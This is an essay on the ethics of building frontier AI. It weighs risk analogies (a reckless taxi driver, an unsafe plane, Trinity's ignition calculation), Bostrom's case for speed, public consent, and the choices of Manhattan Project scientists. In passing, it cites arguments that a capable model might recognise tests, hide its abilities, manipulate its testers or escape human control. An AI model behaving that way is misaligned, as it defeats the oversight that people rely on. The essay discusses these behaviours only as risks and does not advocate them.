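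Whether the blockade was justified depends on whether it was likely to persuade anyone. Levy (2025) quotes Reichstadter as willing to do "whatever it nonviolently takes" because his children's future is at stake. That explains his motive, but it doesn't show that a blockade helps his children more than a rally would. Elmore expelled Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. Kaufmyn herself now wants to concentrate on San Francisco's legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". Even people who think normal appeals have failed may use their time better by applying more pressure through ordinary politics. Pho remarks that the AI safety movement is less open to drastic measures than its urgency would suggest. Timidity may explain some of this reluctance, but much of it makes sense if drastic measures are unlikely to help.

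Unlike the protesters outside, a researcher can sabotage the work. She might secretly spoil a training run and tell herself that she had given the world another month. Saunders mentions that governments have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes, but he would not condone sabotage today, or by anyone but a government. His first principle also counts against it, because she would be making a decision for everyone in secret, and nobody could correct her if she was wrong. If someone sees bad decisions going uncorrected and can find no way to hold the people in charge to account, Saunders thinks the safest default is to leave.

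## The reckless driver and the unsafe plane: risk imposed on others

Critics compare AI developers to people who endanger their passengers, because each time the labs build a more dangerous model, they decide for everyone without asking. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks you to imagine sitting in a taxi with your two closest relatives. A canal bridge has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver, annoyed by the delay, asks whether he should try to jump the gap. You work out that this would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and you say no.

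Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was deciding whether OpenAI should release GPT-5, its next model. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A driver may not take a 1% risk of killing his passengers to save five minutes, unless they agree.
2. He may not do so because the danger is serious, the benefit is tiny beside it and the passengers haven't agreed.
3. Companies that release ever more capable AI expose everyone to a danger with the same features.
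4. Nothing about AI excuses them.
5. So they may not do it.

Häggström asks the reader whether you would give permission, which is a question about what is prudent for you. The argument depends on a judgement about the driver, that he must not go ahead once you refuse. These judgements can differ, because if you foolishly said yes, the jump would be just as dangerous but the driver would wrong you much less.

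OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no catastrophe followed. That outcome is only weak evidence about whether releasing it was reasonable, because a driver who takes a 1% risk still gets across the bridge 99 times in a hundred.

In criminal law, a reckless person knows about a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person fails to notice it. Häggström argues that the heads of the labs can't claim they didn't know about the risk. Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Amodei has put the risk at 10 to 25%. They can still deny being reckless by arguing that the risk is justified.

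### Three differences between the taxi and a lab

Häggström points out that nobody knows the probability of disaster in the AI case, that far more is at stake on both sides, and that Altman, unlike the driver, hasn't asked. He thinks all three differences make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's.

Not knowing the probability doesn't by itself make a gamble worse. If you think the risk of the jump is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, your chance of dying is still 1%. But guesses about the risk from AI differ by factors of ten or more, so the highest ones largely determine the average. Suppose you consider 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally likely. The middle guess is 1%, but the average is 3.7%. If you add three sceptics' estimates of zero and weight all six equally, the average falls to about 1.9%, still higher than the risk in the taxi.

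Ignorance also affects the burden of proof. Häggström thinks developers should convincingly show that the risk is small before they deploy a model. That seems right for the taxi, since a driver who can't see how wide the gap is has even less justification for jumping it. A defender of the labs could answer that few inventions would have reached the public if their inventors had first had to prove them safe, but few inventors thought their invention might kill everyone.

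The claim about larger stakes is the weakest of the three, because Häggström shows that the stakes are bigger but not that they favour restraint. A passenger's decision depends on how the benefit compares with the danger. If you have 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death shortens your life by nearly five months on average, which is absurd for the sake of saving five minutes. The risk would have to fall to about one in four million for the expected loss to equal the time saved. Multiplying the benefit and the danger by the same number doesn't change this comparison, although human extinction, unlike a car crash, would also prevent future generations from existing. However, AI might save lives as well as minutes, so the benefit could grow far more than the danger.

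He could reply that passengers who wait for the bridge still get across. Likewise, if the labs waited until they could show that a model was safe, people would lose only the benefits it would have brought in the meantime. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to move quickly, and it means the taxi analogy supports a pause better than a permanent ban.

The remaining difference clearly counts against the labs. A driver who jumps without a word treats his passengers worse than one who asks first, at least if he had time to ask. (A driver who protests that the taxi behind would have jumped anyway hasn't made the jump any safer.)

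### The plane with a 10% chance of crashing

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) open *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* by asking whether you would still board a plane if half the engineers who built it told you there was a 10% chance it would crash and kill everyone on board. They write that technology companies are racing to put all of humanity on that plane. The 10% figure is the higher of the two typical answers in the 2022 survey of AI researchers, but almost nobody would board at the lower figure of 5% either.

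The plane analogy returned after Hubinger's post in September 2026. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe. This version fits the labs better because the plane at the gate may be fine. A passenger can fly today and still want Boeing to stop work on the next generation, just as someone can use a chatbot every day and oppose building a superintelligence.

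The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called the plane comparison "wildly misleading". Engineers estimate the risk of a crash from well-understood physics and plenty of data, but he regards estimates of an AI apocalypse as "just made-up numbers" (Giansiracusa, 2023). He added that AI experts gain when people think their technology is immensely powerful, whereas no airline gains by telling customers that flying is dangerous.

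Giansiracusa is right about the numbers. As Axios explains, a researcher who says 10% may mean that she is enormously uncertain about something unprecedented. But suppose the engineers told you that they had never built anything like this plane, didn't fully understand why it flew and couldn't calculate the chance of a crash. You would have good reason not to board, even without a number. Giansiracusa's objection succeeds only if the experts' worry is worthless too. Worry from the people who built the plane is harder to ignore than a stranger's bad feeling about the flight, even if some of the builders have something to sell.

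Aircraft are also easier to test. Häggström gives three reasons why labs' pre-release tests can't do what a test flight does. No finite number of tests covers every situation a model will face once millions of people use it. A capable model, unlike a plane, may recognise a test and hide what it can do. And testers must run the model before they know whether that is safe, so if it were dangerously good at manipulating people, they would be the first it could manipulate.

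### How much risk is acceptable

Driving a taxi always carries some risk of killing the passengers. Häggström wouldn't object to a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal accident. He thinks even crossing the street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. So the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk must lie somewhere above 10⁻³⁰.

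One way to look for it is to count expected deaths, meaning the average number of people who would die if we could take the same gamble many times. For a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion of us, the sum is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000.

Häggström calls this "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But the same gamble looks trivial if we consider only one person, whose one-in-a-million chance of dying is roughly the risk people accept for a few hours' driving.

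He doesn't think the calculation settles the matter. It resembles Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies a lifetime of piety. If we always multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes, anyone who can describe a large enough disaster can talk us into almost anything. The problem gets worse if we include future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ people could still live on this planet, which would make a one-in-a-million risk equivalent to 10 billion expected deaths. Häggström has some sympathy for this reasoning but now considers it an impractical detour, since he sees no need to argue about people a million years from now when AI might kill everyone we know by 2030.

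In February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, published *Should GPT exist?*. *Should GPT exist?* defined your "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe you would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", which would mean 160 million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone.

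Häggström treats this number as the risk below which Aaronson would not halt AI development, partly because AI might protect us from other dangers. Aaronson's definition is narrower, since it mentions only knowledge. Other readers took the 2% for his estimate of how likely the catastrophe was. Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, replied that he had never said so, but then gave about 2% as the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and on balance he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. So he gave the same number twice, once for the risk he would accept and once for the risk he thought we faced. (He may no longer hold either view. In a later post about Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he conceded that they had seen further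 ahead than he had, and said the least he could do was update.)

The name "Faust parameter" points to a weakness in the case for going ahead, because Faust, the scholar of legend who made a bargain with the devil, staked his own soul. A mountaineer may accept a 2% chance of death for a great summit, and few people would say that she wrongs anyone by going, but she may not force a stranger to climb with her. An AI catastrophe would kill Aaronson along with billions of people who have never wondered about quantum gravity, and many of them would set their own limit far below 2%. Häggström says only that his own limit is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages.

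### Adding up the releases

Anyone who accepts a 2% risk has to say whether it applies to one model or to all of them. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, Häggström warns, companies will presumably think it acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude and Gemini. If each release independently carries a 2% risk, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in *n* releases is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

This passes one half at the 35th release, where it reaches 50.7%. With several companies releasing models, that might take only a few years.

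The formula treats the risk from each release as independent of the others, which may be wrong. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that the usual way of building AI is badly flawed, in which case each release carries a 10% risk, and an 80% chance that it is sound and releases carry no risk. The first release still carries a 2% risk (20% of 10%), but the total risk can never exceed 20%, however many releases there are, because that is the chance that the flaw exists.

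| Number of releases | Independent 2% risks | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 13.0% |
| 35 | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 20.0% |

If the releases might share a flaw, each safe release is also evidence that the flaw doesn't exist. After 35 safe releases, the chance that it exists would fall from 20% to about 0.6%. If each release instead carried an independent 2% risk, the 36th would be as dangerous as the first.

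We can't take much comfort from this, because both models hold the danger per release constant, and it probably rises as AI becomes more capable. An AI too weak to escape human control will do no harm even if its design is flawed, so a hundred safe releases of weak systems are little evidence that the first strong one will be safe. Häggström similarly thinks the labs' safety tests have seemed to work mostly because no AI has yet been capable enough to seriously challenge them.

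The remedy is to treat the Faust parameter as a limit on the total risk from all releases. If the risks are independent, someone who will accept 2% in total over 35 releases can allow each release only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. The companies also have to share this limit, because each company's models can kill the others' customers. A company that judges only its own next model could be right that the model's risk is acceptable and still contribute to a total risk that nobody should accept.

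### The calculation about igniting the atmosphere

Häggström finds one earlier case in which people knowingly risked all life on Earth. During the Second World War, physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller worked through the problem in a report for the Los Alamos laboratory. An explosion heats the surrounding air so much that nitrogen nuclei may fuse, which releases energy and heats the air further out. The reaction keeps spreading only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. The main loss is energy radiated by electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Wherever the physicists were unsure of a quantity, they assumed the more dangerous value, and the losses still outweighed the gains.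 The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but only bombs much larger than any then under consideration could have produced them.

They concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" such a reaction to spread. But they could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning", and they wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable".

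Häggström compares OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023 to the Manhattan Project's decision to go ahead with Trinity, the first nuclear test, in July 1945. OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to "autonomously replicate and gather resources", and released it even though the company acknowledged in its technical report that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks".

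Häggström, however, wrongly implies that the physicists had finished their report before Trinity. It is dated August 1946, more than a year after the test, and they were also considering hydrogen bombs, which nobody had yet built. Their closing caution is therefore poor evidence of what anyone believed in July 1945. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists already knew before the test that ignition was impossible, and Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets on it. But James Conant, the president of Harvard, who was watching, thought for an instant that ignition had happened when the white light seemed to last for seconds.

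The episode is therefore a weaker precedent for recklessness than Häggström suggests, but it gives critics a standard to hold the labs to. The bomb physicists identified the reaction they feared, chose pessimistic values for every uncertain number and still found a margin of safety. Nobody has done anything comparable for superintelligence, and no physicist at Trinity is known to have put the danger above 10%, as Hubinger does for AI.

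A calculation can also contain a mistake. If one in 10,000 arguments of this kind has a serious error, then an argument that puts the risk at one in a billion can't justify nearly that much confidence, and we should worry more about the chance of error than about the calculated risk. Outsiders can help find mistakes, but secrecy kept most outsiders away. In 1946, before the first underwater test, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman worried that a bomb might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider. He also feared that the public would turn against science if it learned how flimsy the safety argument had been.

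### When staying put is also dangerous

A passenger who refuses to board is safe in the airport. Suppose instead that the airport is on an island where a volcano is about to erupt, and this is the last flight out. Most people would then board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, and they would be right to.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks we are on the island. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might cure. He therefore rejects the comparison of AI with Russian roulette. Like the defender of the labs who compares them with a surgeon, he prefers "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The patient in his analogy has severe heart disease and perhaps only months to live without the operation.

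His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose annual risk of death is so low that life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life when

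(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. In the taxi, it was about one in four million. Nearly all of the difference comes from what the passengers stand to gain.

Ordinary causes kill 8,000 people in a little over an hour. By the same reasoning, a release with 8,000 expected deaths would make up for its risk only if it brought the end of all deaths from ordinary causes forward by at least that long, which a slightly better chatbot probably won't do.

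Bostrom's 97% depends heavily on having only two options. A heart patient can sometimes wait for a better surgeon. Similarly, delay is often worthwhile when Bostrom allows the danger to fall as safety research advances. In most of these cases the best delay is a few years or less, though it can be much longer if the risk starts very high and falls slowly. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. This puts his position closer to that of the passengers who wait for the bridge than his opening comparison suggests.

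Bostrom also counts only the lifespans of people now alive, and averages them. A reader of the paper pointed out that by this arithmetic we should also accept a treatment that killed 97 of every 100 people and gave the other three 1,400 years each, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. Bostrom can say that he is addressing only part of the problem, and he does leave future generations for later work. But the example shows that a longer average life isn't enough to justify killing people.

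A commenter in an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* identified another weakness in the surgery comparison. Real patients decide for themselves whether to have an operation, and they may care about things other than extra years, such as whether their children will be happy or whether the world will go on without them. In Bostrom's version, a planner who adds up everybody's life expectancy decides for them. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, suspects that if you offered ordinary people a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030, most would think you were crazy. He calls it paternalism to override them on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests.

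### Who has to agree

Doctors usually need a patient's informed consent before they operate. If companies needed the same from everybody they put at risk, a single refusal anywhere in the world would stop them. Asveld (2006) observes in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice* that medicine typically involves one patient at a time, and that scale is one of the most prominent differences between medicine and other technology.

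The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent is the wrong idea for decisions that affect whole groups. Planners often can't say exactly who will be affected. Informed consent also gives each person a veto, which is unrealistic even for an ordinary engineering project. A weaker rule, such as a majority vote, wouldn't count as informed consent in his view, because individuals couldn't opt out. Hansson's most important objection is that consent only lets people accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should help work out the alternatives.

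Häggström accepts that a universal veto would have halted the technological progress that made the world rich, but he denies that this frees the companies to act alone. Even if their plans succeed, he expects upheaval in every part of the labour market and a radical transformation of society, so he thinks they need the public's "democratically legitimate collective consent". That would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters understood the subject, and in 2025 he saw neither condition met. Replying to Bostrom the following year, he asked for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population and complained that Bostrom had not mentioned consent.

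Aaronson had objected to demands of this kind in 2023. He argued that people who ask who gave OpenAI the right to release language models on an unsuspecting world could equally ask who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power, cars and the internet, all without a vote.

Imposing the risk of cars on others is acceptable partly because the public gained control over it afterwards. Pedestrians never agreed one by one to share the road with drivers, but legislatures set speed limits, license drivers and make them carry insurance. Most pedestrians also benefit from the traffic that endangers them. This is a looser sort of consent than a patient gives, and it works because a society can change its rules after people die on the roads. After an extinction, nobody would be left to change the rules or pay compensation. The printing press is therefore a good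 precedent for releasing a technology whose failures humanity would survive, but a bad one for superintelligence if it might kill everyone.

A supporter of Bostrom could reply that people who are dying now never consented to a delay either, and that if AI could have cured them, a majority that votes to wait has let them die. Those deaths would be a real loss, but if the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to rescue, the labs need permission to go ahead, and the public can make the labs wait without asking the sick.

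It is harder to say whose votes should count. American voters could approve a risk that falls equally on people in Nigeria and Indonesia, who can't vote in American elections, and there is no world legislature to hold a global vote. Häggström's worldwide majority would solve this in principle, though he doesn't say how to organise the vote. And if 60% of humanity voted to board the plane, the other 40% would have to board too. A majority may impose a good deal on a minority, including taxes and traffic, but few people think it may impose a 10% chance of death to get something only the majority wants. A vote would make the decision more legitimate, but it wouldn't make it permissible to impose more risk on the people who voted no.

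## Bomb scientists, tobacco workers and perpetrators: professional duty and blame

The public had no vote on the atomic bomb and learned of it only when one destroyed Hiroshima. Until then, the few people who knew about it had to decide for themselves what they owed everyone else. AI researchers who worry about their own work often look to those few people for guidance. One, writing in Scientific American, is "determined that we not repeat the nuclear weapons story".

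But the physicists set different examples. Leo Szilard tried to keep dangerous discoveries secret and later petitioned the president. Joseph Rotblat left the project. James Franck and six colleagues, including Szilard, sent the government a report. Most of the others stayed and finished the bomb.

### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for England, realised in 1933 that a chain reaction might release the energy in atomic nuclei. If a nucleus struck by one neutron gave off two, those two could strike two more nuclei, and so on. He knew of no nucleus that behaved like this, but he patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he also proposed that physicists show results in the "dangerous zone" only to colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one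 or two other countries. Szilard expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

British physicists were unenthusiastic about the idea and thought Szilard's chain reaction wouldn't work. They were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have believed him.

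That changed in January 1939, when news reached New York that neutrons could split uranium nuclei. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions. People who disagree about AI risk often disagree in the same way about what caution requires.

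By March the Columbia group had found about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with the majority, and the group asked its journal to delay publication. Leading physicists in Britain, Denmark and Washington promised to cooperate. Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused. He believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years off, and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed, as far as he knew, by two refugees. A press release had also wrongly stated that Americans had announced his team's latest discovery first. In April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Weart writes that the publication prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

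Szilard had more success in keeping results secret in 1940. Fermi's measurements had shown that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used in a reactor. Szilard urged the Columbia group to withhold this result, and it did, after Fermi lost his temper again. German physicists got the same measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that in effect explained how to make plutonium. By that summer, a committee of physicists was screening all American papers on fission without government help.

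Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that Grace found Szilard had "at best limited or ambiguous success". According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), his efforts probably slowed the German bomb somewhat, but the German project fell far behind for unrelated reasons, so the delay may have made little difference. The patent achieved nothing. In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb, but Wellerstein thinks the Americans would have built it at about the same time without their letter, because the decisive push came from British scientists in 1941. Szilard is also an awkward hero for people who want AI research to stop, because he wrote the letter to get American research going.

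Szilard's secrecy campaign supports a researcher's decision not to publish a discovery that would make AI more capable. When he started, scientists would otherwise have published as usual, and only a few laboratories could do the crucial experiments. Even so, one refusal wrecked the first attempt. Hatz describes two further objections. Toby Ord cites Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that ideas about AI would leak however well the labs guarded them, so rivals would stay close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy damages an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs.

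Szilard tried to keep results from Hitler, whereas a researcher who declines to publish her discovery usually keeps it only from her employer's competitors. To follow Szilard's example, she might have to keep it from her employer too.

### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. In *Rotblat Account* he recalls that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Towards the end of the year it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their own project, and Rotblat asked to leave.

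The intelligence chief at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets, and produced a thick dossier on him. Rotblat could prove that much of it was invented, and the chief, embarrassed, conceded that it was worthless. But he forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed that Rotblat would say he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

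Rotblat's departure did not noticeably delay the bomb, and it could not influence his colleagues because they did not know why he had left. It is therefore a poor example for showing that resignations work. Whatever Coxon's resignation achieved depended on his being free to explain it. Rotblat's case better supports the view that someone should stop contributing when her reason for contributing has gone, whether or not this changes anything. A commenter on *Remembering Joseph Rotblat born on this day in 1908* mentions two physicists who refused to join the project: Lise Meitner, who helped to discover fission, and Franco Rasetti.

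Rotblat could have stayed to argue, and by leaving he gave up any part in the debates of 1945. His influence came later. He moved into medical physics, arranged a travelling exhibition to teach the British public about nuclear energy, and helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discussed how to prevent nuclear war. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. But several physicists who had stayed until the end also campaigned against nuclear weapons afterwards, so this career did not depend on his leaving. Rotblat was modest about his example, writing forty years later that he could not guarantee he would act differently if the same situation arose.

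### The Franck Report and the petition

The debate was liveliest in Chicago, where the scientists had largely finished their part of the work and had time to think. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, describes younger scientists organising seminars on the future of nuclear energy despite Army orders to meet only in twos and threes.

In *The Franck Report* of 11 June 1945, Franck, Hughes and colleagues described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" unknown to the rest of mankind, and said this gave them a duty to speak. They opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement to control nuclear weapons, if such an agreement was possible. If none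 was possible, an arms race would begin as soon as the world saw that the bomb worked, so America should delay that moment and increase its lead. This second argument also counts against a demonstration. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

The authors knew the physics thoroughly but knew less about the government's plans. On 1 June an official committee had agreed that America should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, told his scientists about this conclusion, but Byers thinks he kept it from them.

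When Franck took the report to Washington, an aide to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. Compton attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb would save, although it did discuss them. A few days later a panel of four scientists, including Compton, Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, said they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

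Szilard then organised a petition to President Truman, and made a moral analogy of his own when he asked colleagues to sign. As Szilard (1945) put it in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, many of them blamed individual Germans for not protesting against their country's crimes. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Germans who kept silent share the guilt for what Germany did, although protesting would have endangered their lives and might have achieved nothing.
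2. We can protest against an immoral use of the bomb without running such risks.
3. So we would have even less excuse for keeping silent.

This kind of analogy is strong because the main difference between the two cases makes the conclusion harder to avoid. A colleague could still deny that bombing Japan would be wrong, and then he would have nothing to protest against. But if he accepted that it was wrong, he couldn't excuse himself by saying that the petition would fail. The same goes for AI researchers who privately think their company is doing something terrible.

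Szilard slightly understated the risks. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) reports that few signers continued weapons work after the war, many because they could not get security clearance and others because they no longer wanted to. Groves also looked for evidence that would let him punish Szilard.

Szilard and 69 others in Chicago signed the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), on 17 July. Groves kept it until August, when one of Stimson's assistants filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bomb fell on Hiroshima.

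Neither document changed how America used the bomb, but the group behind the report went on to form the core of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which took their warnings to the public. Their present-day counterparts are the lab employees who signed the open letter of July 2026 and kept their jobs. Those employees could publish their letter, so we can infer little about its prospects from the failure of two secret documents. A better warning is that the Chicago scientists objected when the bomb was nearly finished and many people already had reasons not to stop. In March 1945 Groves noted that flinching from the bomb's use would make "a complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work.

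### Why most of them stayed

Rotblat asked other scientists why they had stayed after the German threat faded. Most often they mentioned curiosity: they wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and felt they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that even these people were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide, though this was only his impression and he himself had left the project. Richard Feynman told the BBC that in the race against time he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

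Many of the bomb scientists had joined to beat Hitler, yet the project's planners had never seriously considered using the bomb in Europe. As early as May 1943 a committee discussed dropping it on a Japanese fleet, partly because the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. In 1945 Groves agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture", but he still saw a need to go ahead. A researcher who joins a frontier lab to keep a worse company from winning could likewise find that her employer carries on after the rival drops out. She would do well to decide in advance what she will do if that happens, which is the point of Saunders's advice to have an exit strategy.

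The usual defence of staying at a lab today is that insiders have influence. Among the bomb scientists, Niels Bohr made the case for international control to both Roosevelt and Churchill, but Churchill angrily rejected it. The four scientists on the government's panel had more success, but they used their influence to support the bombing, which they may have sincerely thought would save lives. Nobody can cite the Manhattan Project as a case where staying inside made the outcome safer, because the scientists with the most influence did not ask for what their worried colleagues wanted.

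Edward Teller gave the fullest defence of staying and not protesting. When Szilard asked him to circulate the petition at Los Alamos, Teller answered in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945) that he had "no hope of clearing" his conscience and that no amount of protesting would save their souls. He did not believe that countries could outlaw any one weapon, least of all a decisive one. He thought that using the bomb in combat might even help, by convincing people that the next war would be fatal. Above all, he thought that scientists had no special right to decide how the bomb was used just because, by an accident of history, they had built it. He believed they should give the public the facts and let the people choose.

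A researcher at a frontier lab could similarly say that it is not her place to decide whether the world should have superintelligence, only to tell the world honestly what she knows. This is a respectable position, but it commits her to telling the world, and in Teller's case the public knew nothing of the bomb until after the decision. Teller later told the story differently, saying in an interview that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition and that he was ashamed of having listened. According to Wellerstein's blog post *Martian perspectives* (2012), he sometimes even claimed to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima.

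### How an AI researcher's position differs

The bomb scientists could separate building the bomb from using it. A finished bomb does nothing until somebody decides to drop it, so it made some sense to wait for the test and argue afterwards about using it on Japan. There may be no such pause with superintelligence. If the danger is that it escapes human control, switching it on might be the fatal step. Researchers who plan to join the debate once they know whether it works are therefore following a precedent that doesn't fit.

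Most of the other differences concern how free the scientists were. The Manhattan Project was a secret state programme in a world war. When Rotblat asked to leave, he was accused of spying and wasn't allowed to explain why he was going. A researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI can resign, find other well-paid work and write about her reasons. She may be giving up a fortune, which makes it tempting to stay and to believe that staying is right. But temptation is a weaker excuse than wartime security rules, so if her work is wrong, she has less excuse for continuing it than Rotblat's colleagues had.

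Other differences make it less clear that her work is wrong. The physicists were building a weapon, while most AI researchers are building a product for ordinary use and hope nobody dies. The physicists also agreed that a bomb, if it worked, could destroy a city. AI researchers disagree about whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Hatz lists disagreement about the risks among the reasons critics give for distrusting nuclear comparisons.

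On the other hand, the bomb scientists had an enemy who really was trying to build the same weapon, at least for a time. Until late 1944 that gave them a far better reason to hurry than the fear that another American company might get there first. (Whether competition with China supplies a similar reason is a separate question.)

Szilard told his colleagues that they carried extra responsibility because they alone knew enough to form an opinion. Staff at frontier AI labs can't say quite that in 2026, when politicians and newspapers argue about extinction every week. But they still see models and test results that the public doesn't, and Szilard's argument applies to them on those matters.

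### Tobacco workers, Midgley and Eichmann

People usually bring up Szilard and Rotblat to suggest what a researcher should do, and other figures to say how bad she is if she doesn't. Geoffrey Miller, in the 2025 discussion where he made his comparison with parents, also wanted society to call the people behind the AI companies evil and ostracise them. The participants then argued about which historical villains, if any, AI researchers resemble.

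An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable thought that working at an AI lab requires less of a moral failing than working for a tobacco company, even though a lab could do far more damage. Miller called this special pleading. He replied that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while superintelligence could kill 8 billion. He thought AI researchers felt superior to tobacco workers only because society had spent decades stigmatising tobacco and had not yet begun to stigmatise AI.

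The employee answered that we shouldn't judge people's character by multiplying deaths they don't expect to happen. Those who spread communism in the late nineteenth century, for example, were not unusually evil, whatever the consequences. That seems right about character, but the defense is easier to make for colleagues who have never thought much about the danger than for the employee, who had thought about it a good deal. The employee believed that this work reduced the risk of catastrophe on balance, but saw about a 25% chance that it was a horrible mistake and immensely harmful.

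Whether a 25% chance of error is acceptable depends on how much harm the error would do. Suppose the work lowers the risk of extinction by 1 point if the employee is right and raises it by *k* points if not. On average it lowers the risk by

0.75 − 0.25*k*

points, which is positive only if *k* is less than 3. So the employee needs to believe that the harm from being wrong would be less than three times the benefit from being right. That may be true, but "immensely harmful" is not a reassuring description of the downside. It is to the employee's credit to have stated the odds at all, and doing so also rules out any later plea of not having known.

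Another participant suggested two figures for the case in which AI turns out badly. One was Thomas Midgley, the American engineer who developed leaded petrol and insisted it was safe even when shown evidence that it wasn't. The other was Teller, who the participant thought was simply fascinated by engineering ever larger hydrogen bombs. Teller's letter to Szilard partly supports this view, since he wrote that he worked on the bomb because "the problems interested me". But he also called the work terrible and said he would quit if Szilard convinced him that it was wrong, which suggests he had considered the moral question.

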